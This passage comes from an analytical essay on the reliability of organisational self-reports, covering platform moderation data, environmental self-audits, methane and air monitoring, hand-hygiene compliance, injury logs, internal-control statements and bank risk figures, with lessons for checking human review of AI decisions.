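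These arguments make a deliberate plan to deceive unlikely, but they don't fully excuse the companies. X and Meta had the same inconsistencies in late 2025 as in late 2023, although researchers had since published them. Platforms can also correct a summary after publishing it. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the first version after about five weeks. A company that leaves a known contradiction in place for two years is at best indifferent to whether its reports are true. This also matters to users, because the database is supposed to contain the same information they receive. If X's labels are wrong in both places, X has told people that no software was involved in removing their posts when it was.

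### Why the comparison cannot show which report is wrong

If both reports cover the same decisions and use "automated" in the same sense but give different shares, at least one share must be wrong by half the difference or more, because the two errors add up to at least the full difference. If TikTok's 45% and 95% had covered the same decisions, at least one of them would have been wrong by at least 25 percentage points.

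But the comparison doesn't determine t, the true share. If t was 45%, only the records were wrong, and if it was 95%, only the summary was. It could also have been 70%, with each wrong by 25 points, or 30%, with both too high. If the platform used "automated" in two senses, both figures might even be correct, and the mistake would be presenting them as the same measure.

When a company's records and summary disagree, other evidence can suggest which is more accurate. X's records leave out millions of actions and have implausible dates, and X says its moderation includes software acting on content without human review. Meta describes its systems similarly. Both companies' summaries are probably more accurate than their records, so the records probably overstate human involvement. The evidence about YouTube's adverts is weaker. On 5 October 2023 YouTube recorded 732,000 decisions, more than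 six times its usual daily number, nearly all of them about adverts and marked as not automated. Trujillo and colleagues found this implausible, but an employee who blocked one large advertiser might have produced a similar spike.

Agreement between the reports would prove less than disagreement does. The reports will agree if a company generates both from the same mislabelled dataset, and comparing them cannot reveal a decision that the company left out of both. Even a correct "not automated" label is at most evidence that a person took part, and doesn't show that a moderator thought about the post.

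To find out which report is right, someone has to compare both with the platform's internal data, which *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes as a further step. So far the European Commission has mostly talked to the companies. According to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, Commission staff discussed inconsistencies between the two reports with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, and the participants committed to publishing "the most accurate data possible".

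## How accurate are companies' environmental self-reports?

Comparing a platform's two reports can reveal a contradiction but not which report is true, because the same company wrote both. Environmental regulators can get independent evidence by sending an inspector to a firm that would otherwise report on itself, and often by measuring pollution from outside.

### An experiment with one form

Norway's environmental agency ran a controlled test of self-reporting between 2007 and 2010. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) reports the results. Telle, a researcher at Statistics Norway, helped the agency set up the experiment.

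The agency was starting to enforce rules on hazardous substances in manufactured goods, after barely enforcing them before. About 2,000 Norwegian firms imported toys, electronics, construction products and similar goods from Asia. The agency could audit only a fraction of them and knew little about which ones broke the rules, so it grouped firms by business, size and potential for harm, then chose firms at random within those groups.

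It also decided at random who would fill in the audit form. Some firms filled in the form, which was about eight pages long, and posted it back. At others, an inspector visited and filled it in. The questions covered what the firm knew about the rules, which hazardous substances its products contained and how it handled waste. All firms in the same category got the same form, whoever filled it in. An official then read each completed form and recorded whether the firm was breaking any rule.

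Regulators normally inspect the firms they suspect, so inspected firms would show more violations than self-reporting firms even if every firm told the truth. Norway avoided this problem by assigning firms to the two groups at random, so apart from chance, both groups should have broken the rules equally often.

The agency carried out 534 audits, 114 of them on site. Inspectors found at least one violation at 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the self-audits disclosed one. This 24-percentage-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference rises to 28 points when Telle adjusts for the year and the category of firm.

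Telle's paper also says that self-audits detected violations in "80 percent fewer" firms, but the drop from 54 to 30 is about 44% (24/54), so self-audits revealed roughly 56% of the firms that an inspector would have caught. Inspectors did find violations at 80% more firms than self-audits did (24/30).

Telle interprets the difference as evasion but acknowledges that some firms may not have known the rules. An importer may honestly not know that a toy contains a banned substance, or may have avoided finding out. The experiment cannot separate these firms from those that lied. It also cannot show how much the hidden violations mattered, because the agency did not record their severity.

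### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 100 firms fill in the form themselves, on-site audits are always right, and firms never report violations they do not have. Then 54 of the firms have a violation and 30 report it. The other 70 send a clean report, but 24 of them (34%) have a violation.

Before reading the form, the agency should have put the chance of a violation at 54%. A clean report lowers it to 34%, so the report is informative, but about one in three of the firms that send one is still breaking the rules. In general, if a share v of firms have a violation and a share d disclose one, then

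$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{v-d}{1-d}$$

Both assumptions are doubtful. Inspectors may miss violations, and Telle notes that the two kinds of audit may detect different violations. A firm might admit to something an inspector would have overlooked. In either case, more than 54% of firms have a violation, and a clean report is less reassuring.

False alarms are also possible, because the official could not always tell from a form whether a firm had broken a rule. A firm might also misunderstand a question and report a violation it hadn't committed. The table shows how errors would change the result for 100 firms, using invented but plausible figures.

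| Assumption | Firms with a violation | Violators among the 70 clean reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors by inspectors, no false admissions | 54 | 24 | 34% |
| Inspectors miss one violating firm in ten | 60 | 30 | 43% |
| 5 of the 30 admissions are false | 54 | 29 | 41% |
| 5 of the inspectors' 54 findings are false | 49 | 19 | 27% |
| 5 false findings in each kind of audit | 49 | 24 | 34% |

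Only false alarms confined to the on-site audits make clean reports look better. The same officials judged both sets of forms, so any tendency to see violations that weren't there probably affected both, in which case the errors cancel out. The true figure is therefore more likely to be above 34% than below it. Chance adds more uncertainty, and if the 30% is exact, the standard error of 5 points gives a range of about 20% to 48%.

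The figure also depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose only 10% of firms in an industry broke the rules, and violators were as candid as in Norway. Of 1,000 firms, 100 would have a violation and about 56 would admit it, leaving 44 violators among 944 clean reports, or under 5%. Clean reports would be far more reliable than in Norway, even though violators were no more honest. To judge how far to trust a clean report, a regulator therefore needs an independent estimate of how many firms break the rules.

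### A warning did nothing, but an audit helped

Before the audits began, the agency wrote to a random selection of the firms, warning that it would audit more importers, that it could report serious violations to the police, and that firms would have to pay for their audits. Auditors later found violations at 41% of the firms that received the letter and 33% of those that didn't. This is the opposite of what a warning should produce, but the difference isn't statistically significant and shrinks to 2 points after adjustment.

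Telle suggests that firms expected a second chance. The agency normally responds to a violation with a warning and punishes only firms that then fail to cooperate, so a firm loses little by waiting to be caught. Some firms may also not have read or believed the letter. But in their review of the wider research, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack (2014) conclude that traditional monitoring and enforcement deter violations to an important extent.

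Audits did reduce later violations. The agency re-audited many firms the following year and found violations at 26% of them, compared with 41% of firms it had not audited the year before. An on-site audit reduced the violation rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12.

Part of this improvement may not be real. Four in five audits were self-audits, so some firms may have learned to give better answers rather than to sell safer goods. Telle still finds an effect of 13 points after adjusting for the type of the later audit, but this doesn't rule out that possibility.

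### Reported and measured methane

Methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas, is probably the best case for checking self-reports against physical measurements. Aircraft and satellites can detect leaks from wells and pipelines without the operator's cooperation. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports on a recent trial of the satellites.

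An operator usually estimates the emissions it reports by counting its equipment and multiplying by an emission factor, an average rate for each type of source. It can follow this procedure correctly and still report far too little if it doesn't know that a tank is leaking.

The most direct comparison with companies' reports comes from Colorado, where operators must file a yearly emissions inventory with the state. For the *Colorado Ongoing Basin Emissions (COBE) Updated Final Report*, Brown, Moy and colleagues (2025) hired three companies to fly over a representative sample of production sites between May 2024 and February 2025. Two teams then used the measurements to estimate the state's total emissions.

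- One team started from the operators' reports and added the leaks that the aircraft had found and the reports had probably left out. It estimated that emissions were 1.47 times the reported amount.
- The other team ignored the reports and fitted a statistical model to the measurements, with further data on leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. Its estimates were 3.3 to 5.1 times the reported amount for the same sites, and up to 5.9 times when it included sites that the first team could not model.

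The operators had therefore reported either about two-thirds of their methane or less than a third of it. Both teams used the same flights and found underreporting, but their estimates of its size differ widely. The lower estimate also relies partly on the operators' own accounts. Twelve operators, with about 70% of the state's sites, volunteered explanations for the leaks, which helped the team decide which leaks the reports already covered.

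National figures also show a large gap, but it is weaker evidence about companies' honesty. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) used data from 32 flights in 2023 over areas with 70% of US onshore production. It estimated that oil and gas sites there emitted 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, about five times the 1.6 million in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inventory. Most of the researchers work for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, though their results broadly agree with other measurements.

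The EPA's inventory is a government estimate based on data reported by industry, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions Over Four Times*. The EPA may have attributed much of the methane to the wrong areas. It assigns 6.1 million of its 7.7 million tonnes to areas the aircraft didn't measure, which have only 30% of production. If those areas emit as much per unit of production as the measured ones, the national total is about 11.3 million tonnes, or 1.5 times the EPA's figure. MacKay and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative emission factors explain part of the discrepancy. A fivefold gap between an official figure and a measurement therefore doesn't mean that companies hid four-fifths of their emissions.

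A newer comparison checks whether particular leaks appear in operators' reports, so it doesn't rely on emission factors. The campaign groups Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project used satellite data to identify 166 very large leaks at 121 oil and gas facilities in New Mexico between January 2025 and April 2026. According to Big Gas Polluters' *New Data Shows How New Mexico Can Leverage Satellites* (2026), the overwhelming majority are missing from the data operators gave the state. The groups have an interest in finding failures, and some operators may not have known about their leaks. But matching individual leaks is a stricter test than comparing totals, because an overestimate at one site can't hide an omission at another.

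A single measurement flight can't establish how much methane a particular site emitted in a year. *An aerial field trial of methane detection technologies at oil and gas production sites* found that at least half of the sites emitting more than 10 kilograms an hour did not sustain that rate for more than a few days, and that two aircraft systems produced different totals. Averages over many sites are more reliable, so the evidence of underreporting is stronger for an industry than for any single company.

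### Cleaner air on the days that count

An accurate measurement can still mislead if people behave differently during it. Air monitoring in the United States offered a natural test. The EPA decides whether each county meets legal limits on particulate matter, the small particles in polluted air. To save money, it let many monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule it published in advance.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, the economist Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when the air had been much cleaner.

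This pattern is hard to explain in other ways, because neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When the authorities permanently removed a monitor, pollution at that site rose on the days that would have been monitored, which closed the gap and suggests that somebody had been keeping the air cleaner on those days.

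Factories were not necessarily responsible for the difference between monitored and other days. The law penalises whole counties, and local governments were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy on monitored days than on other days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it suggests that officials responsible for clean air also responded to the monitoring schedule.

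*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, found a similar pattern in data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on off days at sites that monitored one day in three. When the office checked sites individually, it found worse air on off days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36%), but at 22 of 609 daily sites (4%).

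The two studies do not fully agree. Zou found no significant gap at sites that ran one day in three, while the watchdog's result for sites that ran one day in six was inconclusive. The watchdog also found no proof of malice at any site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the watchdog's findings, but it still stopped publishing the calendar.

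One case in the watchdog's report suggests that a company could also influence what a pollution monitor detects. In 2017 the Texas regulator gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes. According to a news organisation, the company used the readings to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less pollution.

Governments can also distort the readings themselves. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared official figures from five Chinese cities with readings from US monitoring stations. They concluded that some local governments had misreported pollution between 2015 and 2017, particularly on the worst days. As in the American counties, the misreporting was greatest when an accurate figure would have been most damaging. The average gap between reported and actual figures can therefore be small even if the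 gap is large in the cases that decide whether someone has broken the law.

### What carries over to human review

A regulator could repeat the Norwegian experiment with employers that use AI. It would randomly assign each employer either to describe its human review on a form or to have an inspector fill in the same form at its office. The experiment would estimate how often self-reports leave out a problem that an inspector can find, unlike the ICO's inquiry, which approached employers that seemed likely to automate decisions.

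The Norwegian percentages do not apply to reports about AI oversight, because they depend on how many importers broke the rules, how well importers understood them and what they expected to happen if caught. All three could be very different for an insurer or a police force. The lesson that does apply is that a legal duty to answer truthfully did not make the answers complete, even though the firms knew the agency would read them. Because these audits were compulsory, the result is weak evidence about firms that volunteer to disclose a violation.

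The methane studies are relevant because an organisation can make a false report without lying. An operator that estimates its emissions by multiplying its equipment count by an emission factor hasn't checked how much it actually emitted. In much the same way, an employer might report that managers read every application because its policy requires them to, without checking whether they do.

But an aircraft can measure the operator's gas leak whether or not the operator cooperates. No instrument outside the building can detect whether a manager thought about a candidate or only clicked "reject", and almost all the evidence that might help is in the employer's own systems.

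Having an inspector sit beside the manager doesn't solve this problem, because the manager will probably read carefully during the visit, just as the air was cleaner on monitored days. Researchers could detect the difference in the American case because a satellite also passed over on unmonitored days. An inspector checking human review would similarly need evidence of how the manager worked when nobody was watching.

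## How accurate are safety records?

Hospitals have measured hand washing for years, using staff's own estimates, open and secret observers, and electronic dispensers that count how often staff take disinfectant. Hand washing is therefore probably the best-measured routine safety task that people mostly do unsupervised.

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists five moments when staff should clean their hands, such as before touching a patient. Compliance is the share of these occasions when staff clean their hands.

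### What staff say about themselves

Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022), in *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, asked 93 doctors and 225 nurses at six German hospitals to estimate their own compliance with hand hygiene rules. Trained observers also watched 3,392 occasions for hand hygiene during ward rounds at these hospitals.

| Moment | Doctors: reported | Doctors: observed | Nurses: reported | Nurses: observed |
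|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before touching a patient | 81.0% | 56.9% | 82.4% | 65.0% |
| Before a sterile task | 93.4% | 31.7% | 92.7% | 55.5% |
| After contact with body fluids | 98.0% | 52.0% | 96.4% | 63.0% |
| After touching a patient | 87.5% | 75.2% | 87.8% | 74.2% |
| After touching the patient's surroundings | 71.1% | 55.6% | 76.8% | 67.2% |

Both groups overestimated their compliance at every moment measured. The largest overestimate, 62 percentage points, was for doctors before sterile tasks such as changing a dressing, where observers also saw the lowest compliance. Across the ten pairs of figures, overestimates tended to be larger where observed compliance was lower (correlation −0.87).

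This seems to show that people exaggerate most where they perform worst, but most of the correlation comes from the arithmetic. The overestimate is the reported figure minus the observed one, so a low observed figure automatically makes it larger. If reported figures had no relation at all to observed ones, the expected correlation would be

$$r = -\frac{\sigma_o}{\sqrt{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_s^2}}$$

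where σₒ is the standard deviation of the observed figures and σₛ that of the self-reported ones. In the table these are about 12.6 and 8.8 points, which gives −0.82, almost as strong as the actual result. Lamping and colleagues also divided each overestimate by the largest one possible. The correlation then fell to about −0.6 for each profession and was no longer statistically significant.

The table better supports the simpler conclusion that the self-reports contained almost no information about behaviour. The correlation between reported and observed compliance is −0.26, so higher estimates did not go with better hand washing. *Validity of self-reported compliance and behavioural determinants of observed compliance* (Van Dijk, Nieboer and colleagues, 2023) found the same at nine Dutch hospitals. Agreement between the two measures there was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and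 1 means perfect agreement.

*Comparing observed with self-reported hand hygiene adherence among bedside nurses and physicians* (Kulkarni, Greene and colleagues, 2026) studied staff at two US hospitals for veterans. Nurses reported 95.1% hand hygiene compliance and doctors 91.0%, but observers recorded 46.2% for nurses and 82.8% for doctors. A hospital that relied on the survey would have concluded that nurses complied slightly more often than doctors.

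Self-reports are sometimes accurate. Lamping and colleagues cite a study of three other German hospitals in which reported and observed compliance differed by only two percentage points, and a study from Thailand in which staff reported 82% compliance and observers saw 23%. In all the studies that give percentages, staff reported overall compliance between about 75% and 95%, but their actual behaviour varied far more. Likewise, if two employers both say that managers read nearly every application, one could be right and the other badly wrong.

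### What hospitals say about their staff

Hospitals usually calculate their official compliance rates from audits in which their own observers openly watch staff. These rates are more like an organisation's self-report than a staff survey is, and they are based on observation.

The hand hygiene rates that hospitals report are too high. *Comparing brief, covert, directly observed hand hygiene compliance monitoring to standard methods* (Werzen, Thom and colleagues, 2019) compared the rates reported by infection prevention programmes at several hospitals with those recorded by secret observers who watched briefly. The hospitals' rates were "between 8% and 29% greater", which could mean percentage points or a relative difference. If secret observers saw 50% compliance, a rate 29% greater would be 79% on the first reading and 64.5% on the second.

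*Testing a novel audit and feedback method for hand hygiene compliance* (Scherer, Reisinger and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison at five hospitals in the American Midwest. The standard audits gave compliance rates about 30 percentage points higher than secret observations of less than 15 minutes.

Inflated safety records can also mislead about which staff need help. In *Do physicians clean their hands?*, Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues (2016) had two students secretly record hand washing while working on the wards of a Toronto hospital. The students saw 50.0% compliance, while the hospital's auditors reported 83.7% over the same period. The auditors reported higher compliance among nurses than doctors (85.8% against 73.2%), but the students found lower compliance among nurses (45.1% against 54.2%). The surgical wards had the auditors' highest rate, 91.0%, but the students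 saw 45.7% there, less than in general medicine.

The hospital had earlier reported that compliance rose from 43% to 87% after a campaign that began in 2007. The students' figure of 50% does not prove that the campaign failed. If auditors also measured the original 43% openly, the true starting rate was probably lower, and the size of the true increase is unknown.

The gap between open and secret observation has at least two causes. Staff may behave better when they know someone is watching, and a hospital's own observers may be lenient. A study by Dhar and colleagues, which Infection Control Today reported in 2010, shows that leniency alone can raise recorded compliance. All the observers worked secretly, but those from the unit under observation recorded 79% compliance, while those from elsewhere recorded 58.6%.

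Leniency might also explain an exception. *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* (Zand, Sanaei and colleagues, 2025) found practically the same compliance in nine Iranian intensive care units whether observation was open (58.4%) or secret (60.3%). The paper suggests this is because intensive care staff are used to being watched. But the secret observers were nurses from the same units, who may have judged their colleagues leniently and so hidden a real difference.

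### What happens when the observer leaves

The Hawthorne effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know someone is observing them. It is named after an American factory where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. Electronic dispensers can measure the effect without relying on a second observer's judgement, because they record each use whether or not an auditor is there.

Srigley and colleagues measured how often staff used hand-hygiene dispensers at a Canadian hospital where auditors in white coats stood in the corridors. According to Infection Control Today's *Healthcare Worker Hand Hygiene Rates Increase Three-fold When Auditors are Visible*, staff used the corridor dispensers 3.75 times an hour when they could see an auditor, compared with 1.07 at the same dispensers in earlier weeks and 1.48 where the auditor was out of sight. Use rose only after the auditors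 arrived, so a busy time of day is an unlikely explanation.

*Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Through Comparing Direct Observation* (Hagel, Reischke and colleagues, 2015) used a similar comparison to estimate compliance. A student observed four-bed rooms in a German intensive care unit for 48 two-hour sessions and recorded 51% compliance. The dispensers counted 21 uses an hour during these sessions and 8 an hour during the rest of the same shifts. Each patient's care called for hand cleaning about 11 times an hour, or about 44 times for four patients, so 8 uses an hour implies that compliance was below 20% when the student was away.

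This estimate assumes that patients needed as much care in the unobserved hours, which the researchers could not check. The dispenser records also don't show whether each use came at the right moment, although fewer than 5% of the uses the student saw were unnecessary. Staff knew that the dispensers were recording them but used them much less once the student had left, so at least in this unit, a visible observer changed behaviour in a way that the electronic record did not.

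The effect of being observed fades quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues) found that staff on two transplant wards used dispensers about 2.5 times as often in the room nearest the auditor, but the increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) found that dispenser use at a German intensive care unit returned to its usual level as soon as observation ended.

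In a study by Rahe and colleagues, a student observer recorded 70% compliance with hand hygiene. The researchers reduced this by 24% to correct for the Hawthorne effect, and estimate that the everyday rate was 53%. But they also report that dispenser use averaged 3.9 times per patient per hour with the observer present and 2.6 without, a drop of a third, which would put everyday compliance nearer 47%. The observer's identity seems to matter too, since a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded between 80% and 85% in the same unit.

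Such audits can even show progress that did not happen. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* (McLaws and Kwok, 2018) compared an Australian hospital's compulsory audits with automated monitoring. On a medical ward, the audited rate was 55 percentage points higher than the automated rate in 2014 and 64 points higher in 2015, roughly three times as high in both years. These figures imply that the automated rate stayed at about 30% while the audited rate rose from about 86% to 95%. The audits covered an average of 255 occasions for hand cleaning a quarter, compared with 147,308 for the automated system.

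An announced inspection measures what staff can do rather than what they usually do. If they fail while an inspector watches, they probably lack the skill, time or equipment to do the job at all, but if they pass, the inspector has learned little about how they work on ordinary days. A regulator who watches a manager assess ten job applications can at least find out whether the manager understands the software's scores.

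### Injuries missing from employers' logs

Workplace injuries are a different test of self-reporting, because an injury often leaves a record the employer doesn't control. US employers must log work-related injuries. For 2024 they sent the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, 370,000 annual summaries, according to ISHN's *OSHA Releases 2024 Injury, Illness Data* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys employers about injuries. Researchers can check these reports against claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees' medical bills and part of their lost wages.

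The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* describes studies that compared individual cases in the two sets of records. These studies estimated that the survey missed 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the state and method, although other research concluded that it missed few. Most of these studies date from the mid-2000s, but ForConstructionPros' *Experts Call for Better Use of OSHA Injury Data* reports that two public health researchers, Michaels and Wagner, still found gaps in injury reporting in 2025.

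Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* that compensation records are also an imperfect measure. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that matched cases in six states. The employer survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost working time, and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 injuries appeared in neither.

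Nobody can count the cases missing from every record, so statisticians estimate their number, usually from the overlap between two lists. Suppose a survey lists 600 injuries, compensation records list 800, and 480 are on both. The compensation records contain 80% of the survey's cases. If they also contain 80% of all injuries, there were 1,000 injuries. The two lists together contain 920, so 80 are on neither.

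This method assumes that an injury missing from one list is no more likely than any other injury to be missing from the second. But an injury that a worker tells nobody about will probably be missing from both lists, so the method is likely to underestimate the total.

Employers who leave injuries out of their records are not necessarily hiding them. Robinson (2014) describes a study by Wuellner and Bonauto in which as many as 90% of surveyed employers broke the record-keeping rules, but only 38% under-reported injuries. About half the employers may therefore have broken the rules without leaving out injuries, which suggests that many found the rules confusing or were careless. Researchers who interviewed employers in Washington State for the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed discrepancies between two reporting systems to employers' errors in their logs and survey answers, and to difficulties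 in matching the systems that were not the employers' errors.

An employer's log may also omit injuries the employer doesn't know about, because it depends on workers to report them. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* notes that many workers find reporting difficult, even though US law prohibits retaliation against those who report.

### Checks that nobody made

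A logged check that never took place is much harder to explain innocently. In August 2019 the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in his cell at a federal jail in New York. Officers in his unit had to walk past the cells about every 30 minutes and count the prisoners at set times during the night. They recorded on forms checks that they had not done.

Federal prosecutors compared the forms with video from the unit and charged two officers that November. According to the indictment, nobody made a round or a count between about 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m. The officers had spent much of the night at a desk, where they browsed the internet and for a time appeared to be asleep. In 2021 both admitted knowingly filling in false forms, and prosecutors later dropped the charges under an agreement that included community service.

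A supervisor who read only the forms would have seen a complete record of the night. The forms were examined because a prisoner had died, and they could be checked only because a camera had recorded the area. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that many of the jail's other cameras had not been recording.

### False reports without lying

The jail officers knew that their entries were false, but people who overestimate their own hand washing may not realise they are doing so. Lamping and colleagues attribute part of the overestimate to guessing. People who don't know exactly how well they perform a task tend to give a figure close to their general average, which is too high for tasks they often fail at.

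The wording of a question can make overreporting worse. Doctors in Lamping and colleagues' survey put their hand-hygiene compliance at 87.2% when asked for one overall figure, but their answers about the five moments when hands should be cleaned implied 84.1%. The difference was larger among orthopaedic and trauma surgeons, at 89.9% against 81.7%, and was not significant among nurses. A regulator would probably get somewhat more accurate answers by asking employers how often managers open the lowest-scoring applications than by asking whether a human reviews decisions. But even the doctors' lower estimate was 25 points above what observers saw.

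These surveys can't show whether people honestly misjudge their hand washing or want to look good, and Kulkarni and colleagues list both as possible causes. If misjudgement were the main reason for poor hand washing, giving people accurate figures should improve it. But when Scherer and colleagues sent hospitals the secret observers' results every month, compliance did not measurably change.

Managers can also make a false report honestly, because they may see only the written procedure and the completed forms. The American Hospital Association describes a project that began in December 2008, in which secret observers found much lower compliance than the hospitals had expected. The hospitals had probably relied on open audits.

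People higher up in an organisation can also repeat a lie without knowing it is one. An officer who signs for a round that never happened is lying, but a director who reads the form and tells a regulator that rounds took place may believe it. A company's compliance department could make the same mistake when it reports that people review the company's AI decisions. The department's honesty then matters less than whether it would have noticed if reviewers had stopped reading the cases.

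## How accurate are financial firms' reports about their own controls?

Financial regulation is the closest comparison to human oversight of AI. Listed companies, banks and brokers regularly have to state that their internal checks work, and many of those checks consist of a person reviewing what a computer has flagged. Later events fairly often show whether the statement was true, such as when a company has to correct its accounts, a bank loses more than it said it would, or a lawyer questions the reviewer under oath.

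### Companies that called their controls effective

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires a listed company's managers to state every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective. These controls are the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. An outside auditor must also give an opinion, except at smaller companies. Controls don't count as effective if they have a material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough that a significant error could get into the accounts unnoticed.

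Some controls are automatic, such as software that blocks duplicate payments. Others depend on a person's judgement. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020), a study from the US audit industry body CAQ, describes how companies rely on these. For example, a finance manager might review a monthly list of unusual payments and query any that look wrong. A company that calls this control effective is claiming that the review would catch a serious error, not just that the manager signed the list.

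Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had corrected errors in their published accounts, choosing cases where they could trace the errors to a control weakness. They then checked what each company had said about its controls while the accounts were still wrong. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness, according to their summary of the study. The others had said their controls were effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over time.

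Larger companies, companies that needed to raise money and companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing were less likely to report a weakness. Companies in poor financial health or with new managers were more likely to report one. New managers may find it easier to admit a problem they can blame on their predecessors. The pattern suggests that incentives affected the reports. Incentives may lead a company to hide a weakness it knows about, or to not look hard enough to find one.

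The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a second, larger study, which covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 (20%) had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 acknowledged when they corrected their accounts that their controls had been weak.

The other 211 never reported a material weakness, and some of them may not have had one, since adequate controls can still miss an error. The share of companies with a material weakness that reported it in time was therefore between 20%, if all 211 had one, and 30% (134 of 448), if none did.

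### Why most clean reports may still be true

Both studies looked only at companies whose accounts had turned out to be wrong, and most companies never have to correct theirs. The 70% and 80% figures therefore don't apply to all statements about effective controls.

As with the Norwegian importers, the share of clean reports that are false depends on how common material weaknesses are. If 10% of companies (an invented figure) had a material weakness and 30% of those reported it, only about 7% of clean reports would be false. The true percentage is unknown, because neither study looked for hidden weaknesses at companies that never corrected their accounts.

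The share of companies with control weaknesses that don't report them may be lower than 70%, because a company that reports a weakness early may repair it before it causes an error and so never enter the sample. The share could also be higher, because a weakness that nobody notices leads neither to a report nor to a correction. Rice and Weber say it is unclear whether their results apply to weaknesses that don't lead to corrected accounts.

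The studies are more useful for judging auditors. Auditors had also examined the controls at these companies, and in most cases they missed the weakness or didn't report it. Often, no auditor has checked statements about human oversight of AI.

### The companies that admitted weaknesses fared worse

The second study, by Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, set out to find how the authorities, investors and company boards punished false statements about controls. It found no evidence that companies which had kept quiet were more likely to suffer for it. Companies that had reported their weaknesses were the ones more likely to face consequences once they corrected their accounts. The American Accounting Association gives these figures for them:

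- Class action lawsuits were 5 to 10% more likely.
- The chief executive or finance chief was 15 to 26% more likely to leave within a year.
- A change of auditor was 6 to 9% more likely.
- Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was about 6% more likely, although the evidence for this was weaker.

The researchers' explanation is that a report of weak controls proves that managers knew about the problem. Investors who sue over false accounts have to prove intent. The SEC also has an easier case against managers who admitted they knew something was wrong, as Weber says in the UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015).

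Poor financial health may be part of the explanation. The earlier study had found that companies in poor financial health were more likely to report weaknesses, and such companies may replace their chief executives more often anyway. The researchers adjusted for the size and duration of the accounting error and for the stock market's reaction, but they can't have removed every difference. The finding that companies faced no extra penalty for not reporting weaknesses is therefore more reliable than the finding that they faced one for reporting them. The first finding held even among companies that showed signs of deliberately falsifying their accounts.

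### Banks that predicted their own losses

Banks that trade in shares, bonds and currencies report a figure called value-at-risk. A bank with a one-day, 99% value-at-risk of $10 million expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators check these forecasts against results (backtesting) by counting the days when the loss was larger (exceptions). With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate bank should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

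Banks calculate value-at-risk with their own models, and a low figure saves them money. Under the international Basel rules that applied in the period studied, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its value-at-risk over ten days. Reporting $80 million instead of $100 million therefore reduced the minimum from $300 million to $240 million. To deter underreporting, the rules subjected a bank with five or more exceptions in a year to closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, which reached four at ten exceptions.

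Backtesting is a fairly weak check on any one bank. If a bank's losses exceed its estimate on a share p of trading days, and the days are independent, the probability that it has no more than four exceptions in a year of 252 trading days is

$$P(\text{at most 4}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{252}{k}p^k(1-p)^{252-k}$$

An accurate bank, whose losses exceed its estimate with probability p = 0.01, has about an 11% chance of crossing the threshold by chance. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate twice as often (p = 0.02) has about a 43% chance of going undetected.

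The method is much more powerful when applied to many banks. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected 497 quarterly figures from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. They had overestimated their risk in calm years and underestimated it when a large loss could have caused one of them to fail. The average for the whole period, 0.54, looks like honest reporting because these errors offset each other.

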